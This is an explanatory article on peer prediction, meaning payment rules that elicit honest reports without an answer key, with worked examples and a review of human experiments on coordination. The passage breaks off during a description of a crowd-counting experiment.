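# Do people and AI systems report truthfully when there is no answer key? The evidence on peer prediction

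## Paying for reports that cannot be checked

Label-free elicitation means asking agents for information and rewarding them without access to the correct answer. Researchers also call it information elicitation without verification. Someone who wants information sets a payment rule, and the agents send in their reports. Since nobody has an answer key, the rule can only compare each report with the reports of others. Theorists have shown that such comparisons can reward honesty, in a precise and rather limited sense. Whether people, learning algorithms and language models then behave honestly is a separate, empirical question.

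Suppose an exam board hires graders to mark essays pass or fail. Reading an essay takes twenty minutes and ticking "pass" takes a second, but a grader on a flat fee earns the same either way. If a senior examiner re-marked every script, the board would not need the graders. However, the board does have a second grader who read the same essay. Both graders are more likely to have thought the essay was good if it is, and this correlation is the only information the board can use to check their marks.

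Lehmann's review of more than 25 payment rules, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2025), mentions other cases with the same problem: drug side effects that only the patient feels, the consequences of a policy that nobody adopted, and forecasts so long-term that the forecasters may not live to see the outcome.

A grader's signal is her private judgment of an essay, and her report is what she writes on the form. Before reading any essays, everyone shares the same beliefs about how many are good and how often a good or a bad one strikes a grader as a pass. These beliefs are called the common prior. Once a grader has her signal, she updates them by Bayes' rule, which also changes her estimate of what the other grader saw. Her expected payment is the average of the payments she might get, weighted by how likely she now thinks each one is.

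A strategy is a plan for turning signals into reports, such as "write what I saw" or "always write pass". A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise her expected payment by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. If every such change would lower her expected payment, the equilibrium is strict. In a truthful equilibrium, everyone plays "write what I saw".

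The condition "while the others keep theirs" matters a great deal. When the answer will eventually come out, as with tomorrow's rain, a designer can score each report against the outcome, and honesty is then a dominant strategy: it is the best plan whatever anyone else does, at least for an agent who cares only about average earnings. As Lehmann points out, that guarantee disappears once the reward depends on other people's reports, because the agents are now playing a game with one another. Honesty is the best reply to honesty, and it may be a poor reply to anything else. (A flat fee also has a truthful equilibrium, but an empty one, since under a flat fee every strategy pays the same.)

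### Output agreement

The simplest rule pays two agents when they give the same answer. It became famous through the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two strangers look at the same image and type words, and they score when both have typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2013) report in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that the game collected labels for more than a hundred million images.

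Output agreement works less well when one player knows more than the other. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because she doubts that her partner will recognise the species. The label is correct, but the designer doesn't learn which species it is. Waggoner and Chen prove more generally that output agreement can elicit the best answer according to common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on without end. It does not reliably elicit what each player privately saw.

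The result can be worse than a loss of detail. Waggoner and Chen give an abstract example that can be restated in terms of grading essays. Suppose 40% of scripts are weak and deserve to fail, 35% are good but odd, and 25% are plainly good. The first grader can always tell a weak script from a good one. The second can pick out the plainly good ones but cannot tell odd from weak, so her honest mark for that mixed group is "fail", the likelier verdict. When the first grader sees a good script, there is a 0.58 probability that it is an odd one, which her colleague will fail, so she earns more by writing "fail" too. That makes "fail" her best report for every script, and the second grader's best reply is also to write "fail" every time. Both graders then fail even the plainly good scripts, which they both know should pass. Waggoner and Chen do not claim that real players reason this way, but the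 payment rule does not prevent it.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method that gave the field its name. The method treats each report as a forecast of someone else's report, rather than simply paying people when their reports match.

The designer, called the center, knows the common prior. A rater reports her signal. The center picks another rater, the reference rater, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the reference rater is to make each possible report if the first rater's report is true. It then grades this forecast against the reference rater's actual report with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters expect their best score when they state their real probabilities. The simplest is the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to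 what happened.

The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, because the center makes her forecast for her, which matches her own beliefs only if she reports her real signal. If the reference rater is honest, the first rater does best by being honest too.

The June 2004 version by Miller and colleagues has a small example where this matters. A product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. Raters have a good experience with 85% of high-quality products and 45% of low-quality ones. A rater who has a bad experience now thinks the product is probably low quality, but the next rater still has a 0.54 chance of a good experience, so under output agreement she should lie and report a good one.

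Under the logarithmic rule, if she honestly reports "bad", the center forecasts a good report with probability 0.54. She scores ln 0.54 = −0.62 if the next report is good and ln 0.46 = −0.78 if it is bad, for an average of −0.69. If she lies, the center forecasts a good report with probability 0.71. (The text misprints this as 0.51 at one point but uses 0.71 in later lines.) She then scores −0.34 if the next report is good and −1.24 if it is bad, for an average of −0.75. Lying raises her score slightly more often than it lowers it, but the drop is larger than the gain. The center can avoid negative payments by adding a constant to every payment, which doesn't change anyone's incentives.

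The method requires the center to hold the same prior as the raters and to ask for a signal that covers everything they know that bears on the reference rater. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a mixed review panel who can partly guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal. The form has no box for that guess, so she may distort her report to bring the center's forecast closer to her own. They also list collusion and distrust of the system among the method's limits.

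### A worked example

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, set out a version small enough to solve by hand. A group of kids visits one house on Halloween. It is of type A or type B with equal probability, and nobody knows which. Each kid secretly gets one candy, either M (M&M's) or G (gummy bears). In a type A house a candy is M with probability 0.2, and in a type B house with probability 0.7. A clown then asks each kid which candy they got and pays them according to their own claim and the claim of one other kid, picked at random. The payments come from a generalisation of peer prediction by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings:

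| | Other kid says M | Other kid says G |
|---|---|---|
| **Kid says M** | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| **Kid says G** | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Start with beliefs. Before looking, a kid has a 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45 chance of holding M. The chance that two kids both hold M is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.7² = 0.265. So for a kid who holds M:

Pr(other holds M | I hold M) = 0.265 / 0.45 ≈ 0.589

For a kid who holds G, the chance that the pair is split this way round is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.185, which gives:

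Pr(other holds M | I hold G) = 0.185 / 0.55 ≈ 0.336

Suppose every other kid tells the truth. A kid holding M expects 0.589 × 1.50 + 0.411 × 0.10 ≈ 0.92 for saying M and 0.589 × 0.30 + 0.411 × 1.20 ≈ 0.67 for saying G. A kid holding G expects 0.336 × 0.30 + 0.664 × 1.20 ≈ 0.90 for saying G and 0.57 for saying M. Both kids expect more from telling the truth, so truth-telling is a strict equilibrium. Averaged over the two candies, each kid expects 0.45 × 0.92 + 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.91.

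Comparing the two rows of the table shows that saying M pays better whenever the other kid says M with probability above 1.1/2.3, or about 0.478. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium because 0.589 is above that threshold and 0.336 is below it.

But suppose everyone else says M no matter what they got. The probability that the other kid says M is now 1, far above the line, and a kid holding G earns 1.50 by saying M and 0.30 by saying G. So "everyone always says M" is a strict equilibrium too. It pays 1.50, the most anyone can earn in this game, and the clown learns nothing from the reports. "Everyone always says G" is another, and it pays 1.20. Theorists call these uninformative equilibria because the reports do not depend on the signals. Both pay more than truthful reporting, and when Gao and colleagues had people play the game for money, many groups ended up in the all-M equilibrium.

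The same table has another equilibrium, in which all the kids swap the labels, saying G for M and M for G. A kid holding M then expects the other to say M with probability 0.411, which is below the line, and a kid holding G expects it with probability 0.664, which is above, so each kid does best by continuing to swap. This relabelling equilibrium is worth about 0.94, slightly more than honesty. The reports still carry all of the information, but under the wrong names, so a clown who takes them at face value misidentifies every candy.

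### The Bayesian truth serum

The clown's table only works because its designer knew the 0.2 and the 0.7. An exam board rarely has such numbers. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets around this by asking the agents for a second report. Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. With many respondents, her score is:

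score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer she gave, x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer j, and yⱼ is her own prediction. The sum on the right is the prediction score. It is zero if her forecast is exactly right and negative otherwise, so she should forecast honestly. The logarithm on the left is the information score, and it is positive when her answer is more common than people predicted. Prelec calls such answers "surprisingly common".

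The candy numbers help explain why that should favour honesty. In a very large crowd of honest kids at one house, those with M predict that 58.9% of the crowd holds M, and those with G predict 33.6%. If the house is type B, 70% hold M but the average prediction is about 50%, so M is surprisingly common. Saying M scores ln(0.70/0.498) ≈ +0.34 and saying G scores −0.46. If the house is type A, only 20% hold M against an average prediction of 38%, so saying M scores −0.63 and saying G scores +0.28.

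A kid who holds M gives type B a probability of 0.78, so her expected information score is about +0.12 for saying M and −0.29 for saying G. A kid who holds G gives type B a probability of only 0.27, so she expects about +0.08 for saying G and −0.37 for saying M. Roughly, getting a candy is evidence that it is common, and the kids who did not get one lack that evidence, so each kid should expect the crowd to underestimate how common her own candy is. The clown does not need to know the prior to score the kids this way.

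According to Waggoner and Chen, the truth serum instead assumes that the population is very large and has a common prior, and that any two people with the same signal draw the same conclusions from it. A picky grader and a generous one who both thought "pass" would break that last assumption.

Waggoner and Chen also prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If an expert's peers see nothing useful, their reports are the same whatever the truth is. So if the payment rule ignores who knows what, the report that pays the expert best in one situation pays her just as well in every other, and she has no strict reason to reveal what only she can see. Output agreement doesn't need such assumptions, but it elicits only common knowledge.

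### Why the uninformative equilibria stay

Changing the payments in the table cannot fix the candy game as long as there are two possible answers and a single comparison report. For truth to be a strict equilibrium, saying M must pay more than saying G when the other kid is likely enough to say M, and less when the other kid is likely enough to say G. Matching must therefore pay more than mismatching within each column, as 1.50 exceeds 0.30 and 1.20 exceeds 0.10. This makes always saying M an equilibrium, and always saying G another. It also means that the largest payment in the table is in a matching cell. One of the two uninformative equilibria pays that amount every time, while truthful play pays less on average because it lands in all four cells some of the time.

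With more players, the designer has more ways to set payments. Gao and colleagues show a four-player payment table in which the unanimous equilibria still exist but earn each player only 0.15, compared with 0.50 for truthful reporting. In a second table, unanimity is not an equilibrium, but there are new equilibria in which three players always give one report and the fourth always gives the other.

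Waggoner and Chen explain why this keeps happening. If agents had no signals, any payment rule with a finite set of possible reports would give them an ordinary game in which each agent picks a report and gets paid. John Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium, possibly one where players randomise. The same strategies remain an equilibrium when the agents do have signals. If the others ignore their signals, an agent's own signal doesn't help her predict their reports, so she has no reason to use it. Every such payment rule therefore has an uninformative equilibrium. In the candy game, this argument gives another one that is easy to overlook, in which every kid says M with probability 0.478 regardless of candy, for an average of about 0.77.

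The proof relies only on the fact that payments depend on reports and not on the truth. Spot checks, which compare a small random share of answers with the truth, make payments depend partly on the truth, so the proof no longer applies. Without any checking, a designer can still try to make truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium, which is the aim of later rules such as Correlated Agreement.

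### Truthful reports and true ones

Even in the truthful equilibrium, a report can be untrue, because it matches the agent's signal and the signal may not match the world. A kid who got an M from a type A house and says "M" is truthful, but anyone who takes her report as a sign of a type B house will be wrong. If the clown reads each honest M as "type B" and each honest G as "type A", he will be wrong a quarter of the time when he relies on a single report. Averaging many honest reports corrects for this if the kids' errors are independent. But if every grader is swayed by the same attractive prose style, their reports can all be truthful and wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

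A report can also be correct without being truthful. If 90% of essays deserve to pass, a grader who passes every essay without reading it is right 90% of the time, but is never truthfully reporting a judgment of the essay.

It is unclear what signal a real grader receives. A kid holds one candy or the other, but a grader's impression of an essay is not simply "pass" or "fail". Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces*, argue that agents in practice observe something much richer than the model allows and then reduce it to one of the available reports. They model the agent as seeing a point on a continuous scale and choosing a threshold above which to report "high". Two graders can then read an essay with equal care, form the same opinion of it and report different marks because their thresholds differ. If payment depends on the other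 grader's mark, the choice of threshold also becomes strategic.

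## Payment rules that make truth the best-paid equilibrium

In the candy game, kids who all say M collect 1.50 each, while honest kids average 0.91. Theorists have since designed rules that reverse this order, mostly by asking each agent about several tasks instead of one. It is tempting to sum up such a result as "the rule makes people honest", but that could mean any of four things:

- Truth is an equilibrium, as it already was under the clown's original table.
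- Truth is the best-paid equilibrium. No other equilibrium gives the agents more.
- Truth is the equilibrium that people expect one another to choose.
- Agents reach truth from where they start, for example from a state in which most of them tick "pass" out of habit.

The theorems in this section show that truth-telling is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, though some may pay the same. They do not show what people expect one another to do. The word "focal" can blur this distinction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses it for an equilibrium that pays every agent strictly more than any other, whereas game theorists normally use it for an equilibrium that people expect one another to choose. Higher pay might create that expectation, but only experiments can test whether it does.

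The theorems also don't explain how agents who act independently would come to play the truthful equilibrium, as Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) point out in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. They prove that agents using some learning algorithms settle on reporting truthfully or on swapping the labels, and that agents using other algorithms need not.

### Correlated Agreement

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a rule for paying workers whose accuracy depends on how hard they choose to try. The rule applied to questions with two possible answers. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any number of answers and named the result Correlated Agreement.

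Suppose the kids now visit many houses, each independently of type A or type B. Once the reports are in, the clown picks a house b that both kids visited, another house p that the first kid visited, and a third house q that the second kid visited. Both kids get the same score:

score = 1[r₁(b) = r₂(b)] − 1[r₁(p) = r₂(q)]

Here r₁(b) is the first kid's report on house b, and 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The kids gain a point if their reports on the same house match and lose a point if their reports on different houses match. They must not know which houses the clown will use for which comparison.

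Two honest kids at the same house agree if both hold M (probability 0.265) or both hold G (0.365), for a total probability of 0.63. Candies from different houses are independent, so honest reports about different houses agree with probability 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505. Honesty therefore scores 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 on average. If both kids always say M, they always agree and score 1 − 1 = 0. If one always says M and the other is honest, they agree 45% of the time whether the houses are the same or different, so they also score 0 on average.

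Two kids who both swap the labels agree in exactly the same cases as two honest kids, so they also score 0.125. If only one swaps, they agree with probability 0.37 about the same house and 0.495 about different houses, so they score 0.37 − 0.495 = −0.125.

One formula covers all of these cases. Let f be the probability that the first kid says M when she holds M, minus the probability that she says M when she holds G. Let g be the same quantity for the second kid. With two answers, the general expression that Shnayder and colleagues derive reduces to:

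expected score = 0.125 × f × g

An honest kid has f = 1, a kid who always says the same thing has f = 0, and a kid who swaps has f = −1. A kid who looks at half of her candies and says M for the rest has f = 0.5. A kid's best reply is to be honest if her peer's g is positive and to swap if it is negative. If g is zero, nothing she does affects her expected score. So in equilibrium both kids are honest, both swap, or both ignore their candy, which are the three types that Feng and colleagues find.

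Waggoner and Chen proved that the uninformative equilibrium must remain, but it now pays nothing. Agents also have less incentive to stay in it. A kid holding G who told the truth while the other kids always said M gave up 1.20 under the clown's original table, but she gives up nothing under Correlated Agreement. Experiments are needed to test whether such low pay keeps real people away from the uninformative equilibrium.

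If looking takes effort, it is even harder to move the kids away from all saying M. Suppose the effort is equivalent to losing 0.05 points for each score a kid receives, and that a share h of the other kids are honest while the rest always say M. She can expect 0.125h points from looking and reporting honestly, so the effort is worthwhile only if h is above 0.4. Below that, she does better to say M without looking, even though everyone would be better off if all were honest. Multiplying the payments by ten lowers the threshold to 0.04, but no multiplier brings it to zero.

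### More than two answers

With more than two possible answers, rewarding exact matches can again give people a reason to misreport. When a grader thinks an essay deserves a 1 out of 5, her colleague is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues show that both graders then gain by writing 1 whenever they think 1 or 2, because they now match even when one thinks 1 and the other thinks 2.

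Their solution starts from a table of how signals go together:

Δᵢⱼ = P(one agent sees i and the other sees j on the same task) − P(i) × P(j)

In the candy game, Δ is +0.0625 for M with M and for G with G, and −0.0625 for mixed pairs. Correlated Agreement counts two reports as a match whenever their Δ is positive, even if the reports differ. A 1 and a 2 would then count as a match, so graders would no longer need to merge them.

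No pair of strategies pays more than honesty. When the agents' strategies are deterministic, their expected score is the sum of a subset of the entries of Δ, and randomised strategies give an average of such sums. Honest agents score the sum of all the positive entries, which is the largest sum possible. If either agent ignores her signal, the expected score is zero, because every row and column of Δ sums to zero, so the pair earns strictly less than honest agents would. Shnayder and colleagues call the combination of these two properties informed truthfulness.

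The rule may still pay some less detailed reports as much as honest ones. In an image-labelling task, "ape" and "monkey" may go together with the same set of labels from the other agent. Someone who writes "ape" for both then earns as much as someone who tells them apart.

Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions in 17 online courses to see how common these problems are, treating the grades students gave as their real opinions. The condition under which exact matching is safe held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Correlated Agreement could distinguish all the grades in about half of the questions.

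The designer needs to know only the signs of Δ, which is much less information than the 0.2 and 0.7 the clown needed. If she doesn't know the signs, she can estimate them from each half of the tasks and use them to score the other half. The guarantee is then only approximate, and the number of tasks it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. Because only the signs matter, differences in strictness between graders do no harm on a pass-or-fail scale as long as their opinions are positively correlated.

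### The determinant-based rule

Under Correlated Agreement, honesty is not the best reply to a peer who swaps labels. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) introduces a rule under which honesty is a best reply whatever the peer does. The rule needs at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, so the candy game, which has two possible answers, needs at least four houses.

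The clown divides the houses into two groups. For each group he draws up a 2 × 2 table that counts how often the kids gave each combination of reports. The determinant of a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It is positive if the kids' reports tend to go together, negative if they tend to be opposite, and zero if either kid gave only one answer. Each kid is then due:

payment = det(M₁) × det(M₂)

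where M₁ and M₂ are the two tables. With two houses in a group, the determinant is 1 if the kids agreed on both houses and said M at one and G at the other. It is −1 if each kid said M once and G once but they disagreed on both houses, and otherwise it is 0. For honest kids it averages 2 × (0.265 × 0.365 − 0.185²) = 0.125, so the average payment is 0.125², or about 0.0156. If one kid swaps the labels, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. In the notation used above, the expected payment is 0.0156 × f² × g².

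| What the two kids do | Correlated Agreement | Determinant rule, four houses |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| Both swap the labels | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| One is honest, one swaps | −0.125 | 0.0156 |
| One is honest, one always says M | 0 | 0 |
| Both always say M | 0 | 0 |

Kong calls a payment rule dominantly truthful if it meets two conditions. Honesty must maximise an agent's expected payment whatever the others do. If she believes that at least one peer with relevant information is honest, honesty must also pay her strictly more than any other strategy except relabelling.

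If all of her peers report constants, every table has only one nonzero column. Both determinants are then zero, so she earns zero whatever she reports. Honesty is dominant here only in the sense that no other strategy earns more, and always saying M earns just as much. "Everyone says M" is therefore still an equilibrium, and if looking takes any effort, saying M is strictly better for her than being the only honest reporter. Kong accepts this limit and notes that it is impossible to reward effort when nobody else makes any.

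The payments are also very noisy. With four houses, two honest kids receive 1 about 4% of the time, −1 about 3% of the time, and nothing the rest of the time. The theorems assume agents care only about their average earnings, but a cautious person may also care about risk. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* suggested turning the score into a lottery with two outcomes, and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) returns to this remedy. If a higher score means a better chance of a fixed prize, anyone who wants the prize should want the highest expected score.

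With three possible answers, honest agents can earn nothing on average even when their signals are related. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) gives an example that fits graders who can answer "fail", "pass" or "can't tell". The three answers are equally common, and "pass" and "fail" are informative about the other grader's answer, while "can't tell" is not. The determinant is zero in this case, so the honest graders' expected payment is zero. Correlated Agreement would pay them 0.11 in the same example.

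Kong proves that changing the formula would not help. The proof covers every rule that uses a fixed number of tasks, pays zero on average for unrelated reports, and never rewards an agent for scrambling her signal, whatever the distribution of signals. If both agents have n possible answers, any such rule needs at least 2n tasks to pay anything on average, and its expected payment must contain the squared determinant as a factor. If one grader uses five grades and the other uses pass or fail, the one with five grades must earn zero on average. Correlated Agreement is not subject to these limits because its designer knows the signs of Δ in advance.

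### Why payments alone cannot exclude swapped labels

Both rules pay the same for swapped labels as for honesty. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no rule can, in general, pay more for honesty than for swapped labels unless its designer has outside information. The proof compares two situations that the designer cannot tell apart.

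In a hypothetical mirror town, M is as common as G was in the original town, and G is as common as M was. Honest kids in the mirror town send the same reports, with the same probabilities, as label-swapping kids in the original town, and have the same beliefs about what the others will report. So a clown who doesn't know which town he is in has to pay both groups the same.

Suppose honesty paid strictly more than swapping in every town. Honesty in the original town would then pay more than swapping there, and so more than honesty in the mirror town. By the same reasoning, honesty in the mirror town would pay more than honesty in the original. These two results contradict each other, so honesty cannot pay strictly more than swapping in every town.

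A designer who knows the prior can break the tie if one signal is more common than the other. Kong and colleagues do this in two steps for questions with two possible answers. They first choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium in which reports carry information. Then they fine each agent whenever all the others give the same report. The fine depends only on other people's reports, so it doesn't affect anyone's choice of report, but it lowers everyone's pay when they all give the same answer. The method needs enough agents that honest reports are rarely unanimous. In one example, where the share of people with the more common signal is between 50% and 90%, 30 agents are enough.

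Much less information can be enough to interpret the reports, even if the payments stay tied. Feng and colleagues note that just knowing which signal is more common may help. In the long run, honest kids say M 45% of the time and swapping kids say it 55% of the time, so a clown who knows that G is more common can tell which group he is dealing with. An exam board that knows most essays deserve to pass could do the same.

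Kong and Schoenebeck call relabelling equilibria unnatural and risky because they require extreme coordination, and Shnayder and colleagues also think they are unlikely to be a problem in practice. That is plausible for people who already share the ordinary meanings of "pass" and "fail". But then relabelling is unlikely because of their common language and what they expect of one another, which the theorems do not cover.

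### Hard cases for the assumptions

The proofs assume that the tasks are similar, meaning that agents cannot tell them apart before they get their signals. Suppose instead that the kids can see which houses are type B, while the clown scores all the houses together. A kid who gets a G at a type B house knows that an honest peer will say M there with probability 0.7, compared with 0.45 across all houses. She can therefore raise her expected score by saying M, so truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium.

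The clown could respond by comparing type B houses only with one another. Two honest kids would then agree with probability 0.58 whether they reported on the same house or different ones, so honesty would earn them nothing. Once they know the type of house, one kid's candy gives no further information about the other's. Two graders face a similar problem if they can both see which essays are long and know that long essays usually pass.

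The proofs also assume that each agent gets only one signal per task. Suppose half the houses have a pumpkin on the porch, unrelated to the candy. If both kids say M at houses with a pumpkin and G elsewhere, they always agree about the same house and agree about different houses half the time. They score 0.5, which is four times the honest score and the most that Correlated Agreement can pay with two answers. Truth is still an equilibrium, because a kid who reports pumpkins when the other is honest scores zero, but it is no longer the best-paid one. Shnayder and colleagues recognise this danger and mention graders who might base their reports on an essay's length or its average number of syllables per word. Truth remains the best-paid equilibrium only if the intended signal offers a higher score than any such substitute.

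The last assumption is that each agent uses the same strategy on every task. For Correlated Agreement, Shnayder and colleagues prove that this assumption is harmless if each agent receives the tasks in a random order, because an agent who varies her strategy across tasks then earns the same as one who uses the average of those strategies on every task. Their proof does not extend to the determinant rule, whose payments are not linear in the probabilities of the reports, so Kong has to make the assumption. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) drops it for the determinant rule and lets an agent choose all her reports together, based on all her signals.

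This freedom allows a simple kind of collusion. Two kids visit the same four houses in the same order, and both say M, G, M, G whatever they hold. If the clown groups the first two houses together and the last two together, both determinants equal 1 and each kid receives 1, which is 64 times the honest average. An honest kid paired with a peer who does this earns zero on average, while a kid who copies the pattern earns 1. So honesty is no longer the dominant strategy or the best-paid equilibrium. It is still an equilibrium, because a recent proof cited by Kong shows that honesty is a best reply to peers who use the same strategy at every house.

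If each kid gets the houses in a separate random order, the plan fails, because neither knows which house comes first on the other's list. But if the houses have numbers on their doors, the kids can use those instead.

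## Coordination on uninformative reports in human experiments

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser expected raters to report honestly in practice. They argued that raters who can barely communicate would find it hard to coordinate on anything else, and that many people prefer to tell the truth anyway. If they were right, truth would be focal, meaning that players would expect it of one another. In 2014 Gao and colleagues published the first controlled experiment on this question, in which strangers played the candy game for money.

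### The candy game with real money

Gao and colleagues recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and let each person take part only once. The workers went through an 11-page illustrated tutorial and then had three attempts to score 80% on a quiz, which 79% of them passed. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games. Each person earned $1.00 for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50. A game usually took about five minutes.

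Mechanical Turk workers often associate misbehaviour with rejection or punishment. So that they would feel free to misreport, the experimenters told each player that nobody else saw her candy, that she could claim to have either kind, and that the clown couldn't check. They spoke of "making a claim" and avoided words such as "lying".

Groups of three or four strangers then played together for 20 or 30 rounds. The payment table stayed on each player's screen, next to a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. Players could not send messages, but they could see from the summary if their partners kept claiming M.

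Some groups played under the clown's original table. Others played under a symmetric table that paid 1.50 for any match and 0.10 for any mismatch, which is output agreement. Groups of four played under one of two tables that based each player's payment on all three of the other reports: the one in which unanimity is not an equilibrium, or the one in which it pays less than honesty. Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round.

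### Inferring strategies from reports

It is hard to infer a player's strategy from one report. If she holds M and reports M, she may be honest or she may report M every time, and only the rounds in which she holds G can show which.

Gao and colleagues therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state produces the visible behaviour and may change from one round to the next. Here the state is the player's strategy, written as the probability that she says M when she holds M and the probability that she says M when she holds G. Honesty is (1, 0), always saying M is (1, 1), and always saying G is (0, 0). They did not fix the strategies beforehand but estimated the four that best explained all the reports in a treatment. Under the original table, three were close to honesty (0.99, 0.04), always saying M (1.00, 0.99) and always saying G (0.13, 0.09), and the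 fourth was more mixed (0.82, 0.45). A second algorithm then estimated the most likely sequence of strategies for each player. A game counts as all-M in a given round if every player in it is using the always-M strategy.

The model assumes that a player's chance of switching depends only on her current strategy, not on what her partners have just done, so it can describe a drift towards M but can't explain it. The classification looks sound, because a much simpler method gave almost identical results. That method checks whether everyone's reports fit a single equilibrium from some round until the end.

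### Results under each payment table

| Payment | Group and rounds | Games | Most common equilibrium at the end | Truthful games at the end | Players truthful throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 3 players, 20 rounds | 103 | all-M, about 46% | about 5% | about 15% |
| Symmetric table | 3 players, 20 rounds | 104 | all-G, 36% | under 4% | not given |
| Unanimity not an equilibrium | 4 players, 20 rounds | 103 | random answers, 11% | none | 20% |
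| Unanimity pays 0.15 | 4 players, 30 rounds | 103 | all-M, under 2% | none | 16% |
| Flat $0.90 | 1 player, 20 rounds | 411 | – | – | about 67% |

Under the original table, players moved towards the equilibrium that paid best. The share of games in which everyone said M rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players said M throughout, and another third switched to it during the game. Gao and colleagues put the share of truthful games at 5% in one place and under 4% in another. Players earned 1.13 a round on average, above the 0.91 they would have earned by reporting honestly. A player who stayed honest while both partners always said M averaged 0.84 instead of 1.50, which reduced her bonus by $0.66.

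The symmetric table was designed to make coordination harder, since neither unanimous answer paid more than the other. It helped at first, with 32% of players starting out honest, compared with 16% under the original table. But more than a third of the games still ended with everybody saying G. Players could not talk to each other. In the exit survey, they described noticing that G was the slightly more common candy, at 55%, and deliberately settling on it.

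When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half of the players reported almost as if they were tossing a coin, saying M 54% of the time when they held M and 42% of the time when they held G. Perhaps the table was too complicated for them. The rule itself may also be at fault. If the other three players toss coins, either report pays 0.81 on average, whatever candy a player holds. Honesty then has no advantage, so a group that starts out confused has little reason to stop reporting at random.

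The table that paid $0.15 for unanimity tests whether people choose truth when it pays more than the uninformative equilibria, but only weakly, because its reward for honesty is small and easily reversed. If the other three players are honest, a player who holds G expects $0.39 for saying G and $0.37 for saying M, so honesty earns her two cents more. If just one of the other three always says M, she expects $0.51 for saying G and $0.59 for saying M. By the end, 26% of players were always saying M. Their failure to report honestly under this table is therefore poor evidence about tables that reward honesty more strongly.

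None of the strategies the model found under the four peer-payment tables resembled relabelling, or swapping the labels, as the theorists had expected. A near-swap, (0.16, 0.96), did appear among the flat-pay players, who had nothing to gain from it.

### The comparison with flat pay

Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm, because two thirds of the people on flat pay were honest in every round. The gap is large whether one compares players or groups. Among players, it is 67% on flat pay against about 15% under peer prediction. If one sorts the flat-pay players into imaginary groups of three, about 30% of the groups would be entirely honest, against about 5% of the real peer prediction games. Comparing two thirds of players with 5% of games would exaggerate the contrast, because a game counts as truthful only if everyone in it is honest.

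The zeros for the four-player tables reveal little about how many individual players were honest. If 20% of players are honest throughout and are scattered at random, all four players in a group will be honest in about one game in 600, so we should expect none in 103 games. The shares of consistently honest players are more informative. They were 20% and 16%, close to the 15% under the original table. Removing the attractive uninformative equilibria stopped most groups from coordinating, but it barely increased the share of consistently honest players.

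A more serious problem is that players on flat pay differed from the others in several ways at once: they played alone, saw nobody else's reports and could not gain by misreporting. The experiment had no group on flat pay whose members saw one another's reports, which would have separated the effect of the payments from the effect of playing with others. Workers were also not randomly assigned to payment rules, because the treatments ran one after another and earlier results shaped later designs.

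Honest reporting also took little effort, since a player only had to repeat what was on her screen. Gao and colleagues suspect that people on flat pay did so because it was the easiest thing to do. Their result shows that people who would mostly have been honest can switch to other reports when a peer payment gives them a reason to, but it doesn't show what happens when the honest answer takes work.

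### Counting cameras in a crowd

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) object in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* that the candy game was a game that took no real effort, and that repeated play with the same people is far from normal crowd work. Their own experiment asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, camcorders, binoculars and phones in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34, but the workers did not know that anyone had an answer key.

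To create a tempting wrong answer, the experimenters told some workers that earlier images had contained 60 devices on average. One group earned a flat $0.05. A second group earned $0.01, plus $0.04 if their count was within 1 of another worker's count, which is output agreement with some tolerance. A third group was paid under a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching on an answer that is rare in earlier reports. A match near 60 earned an extra $0.01, and a match anywhere else earned an extra $0.06.

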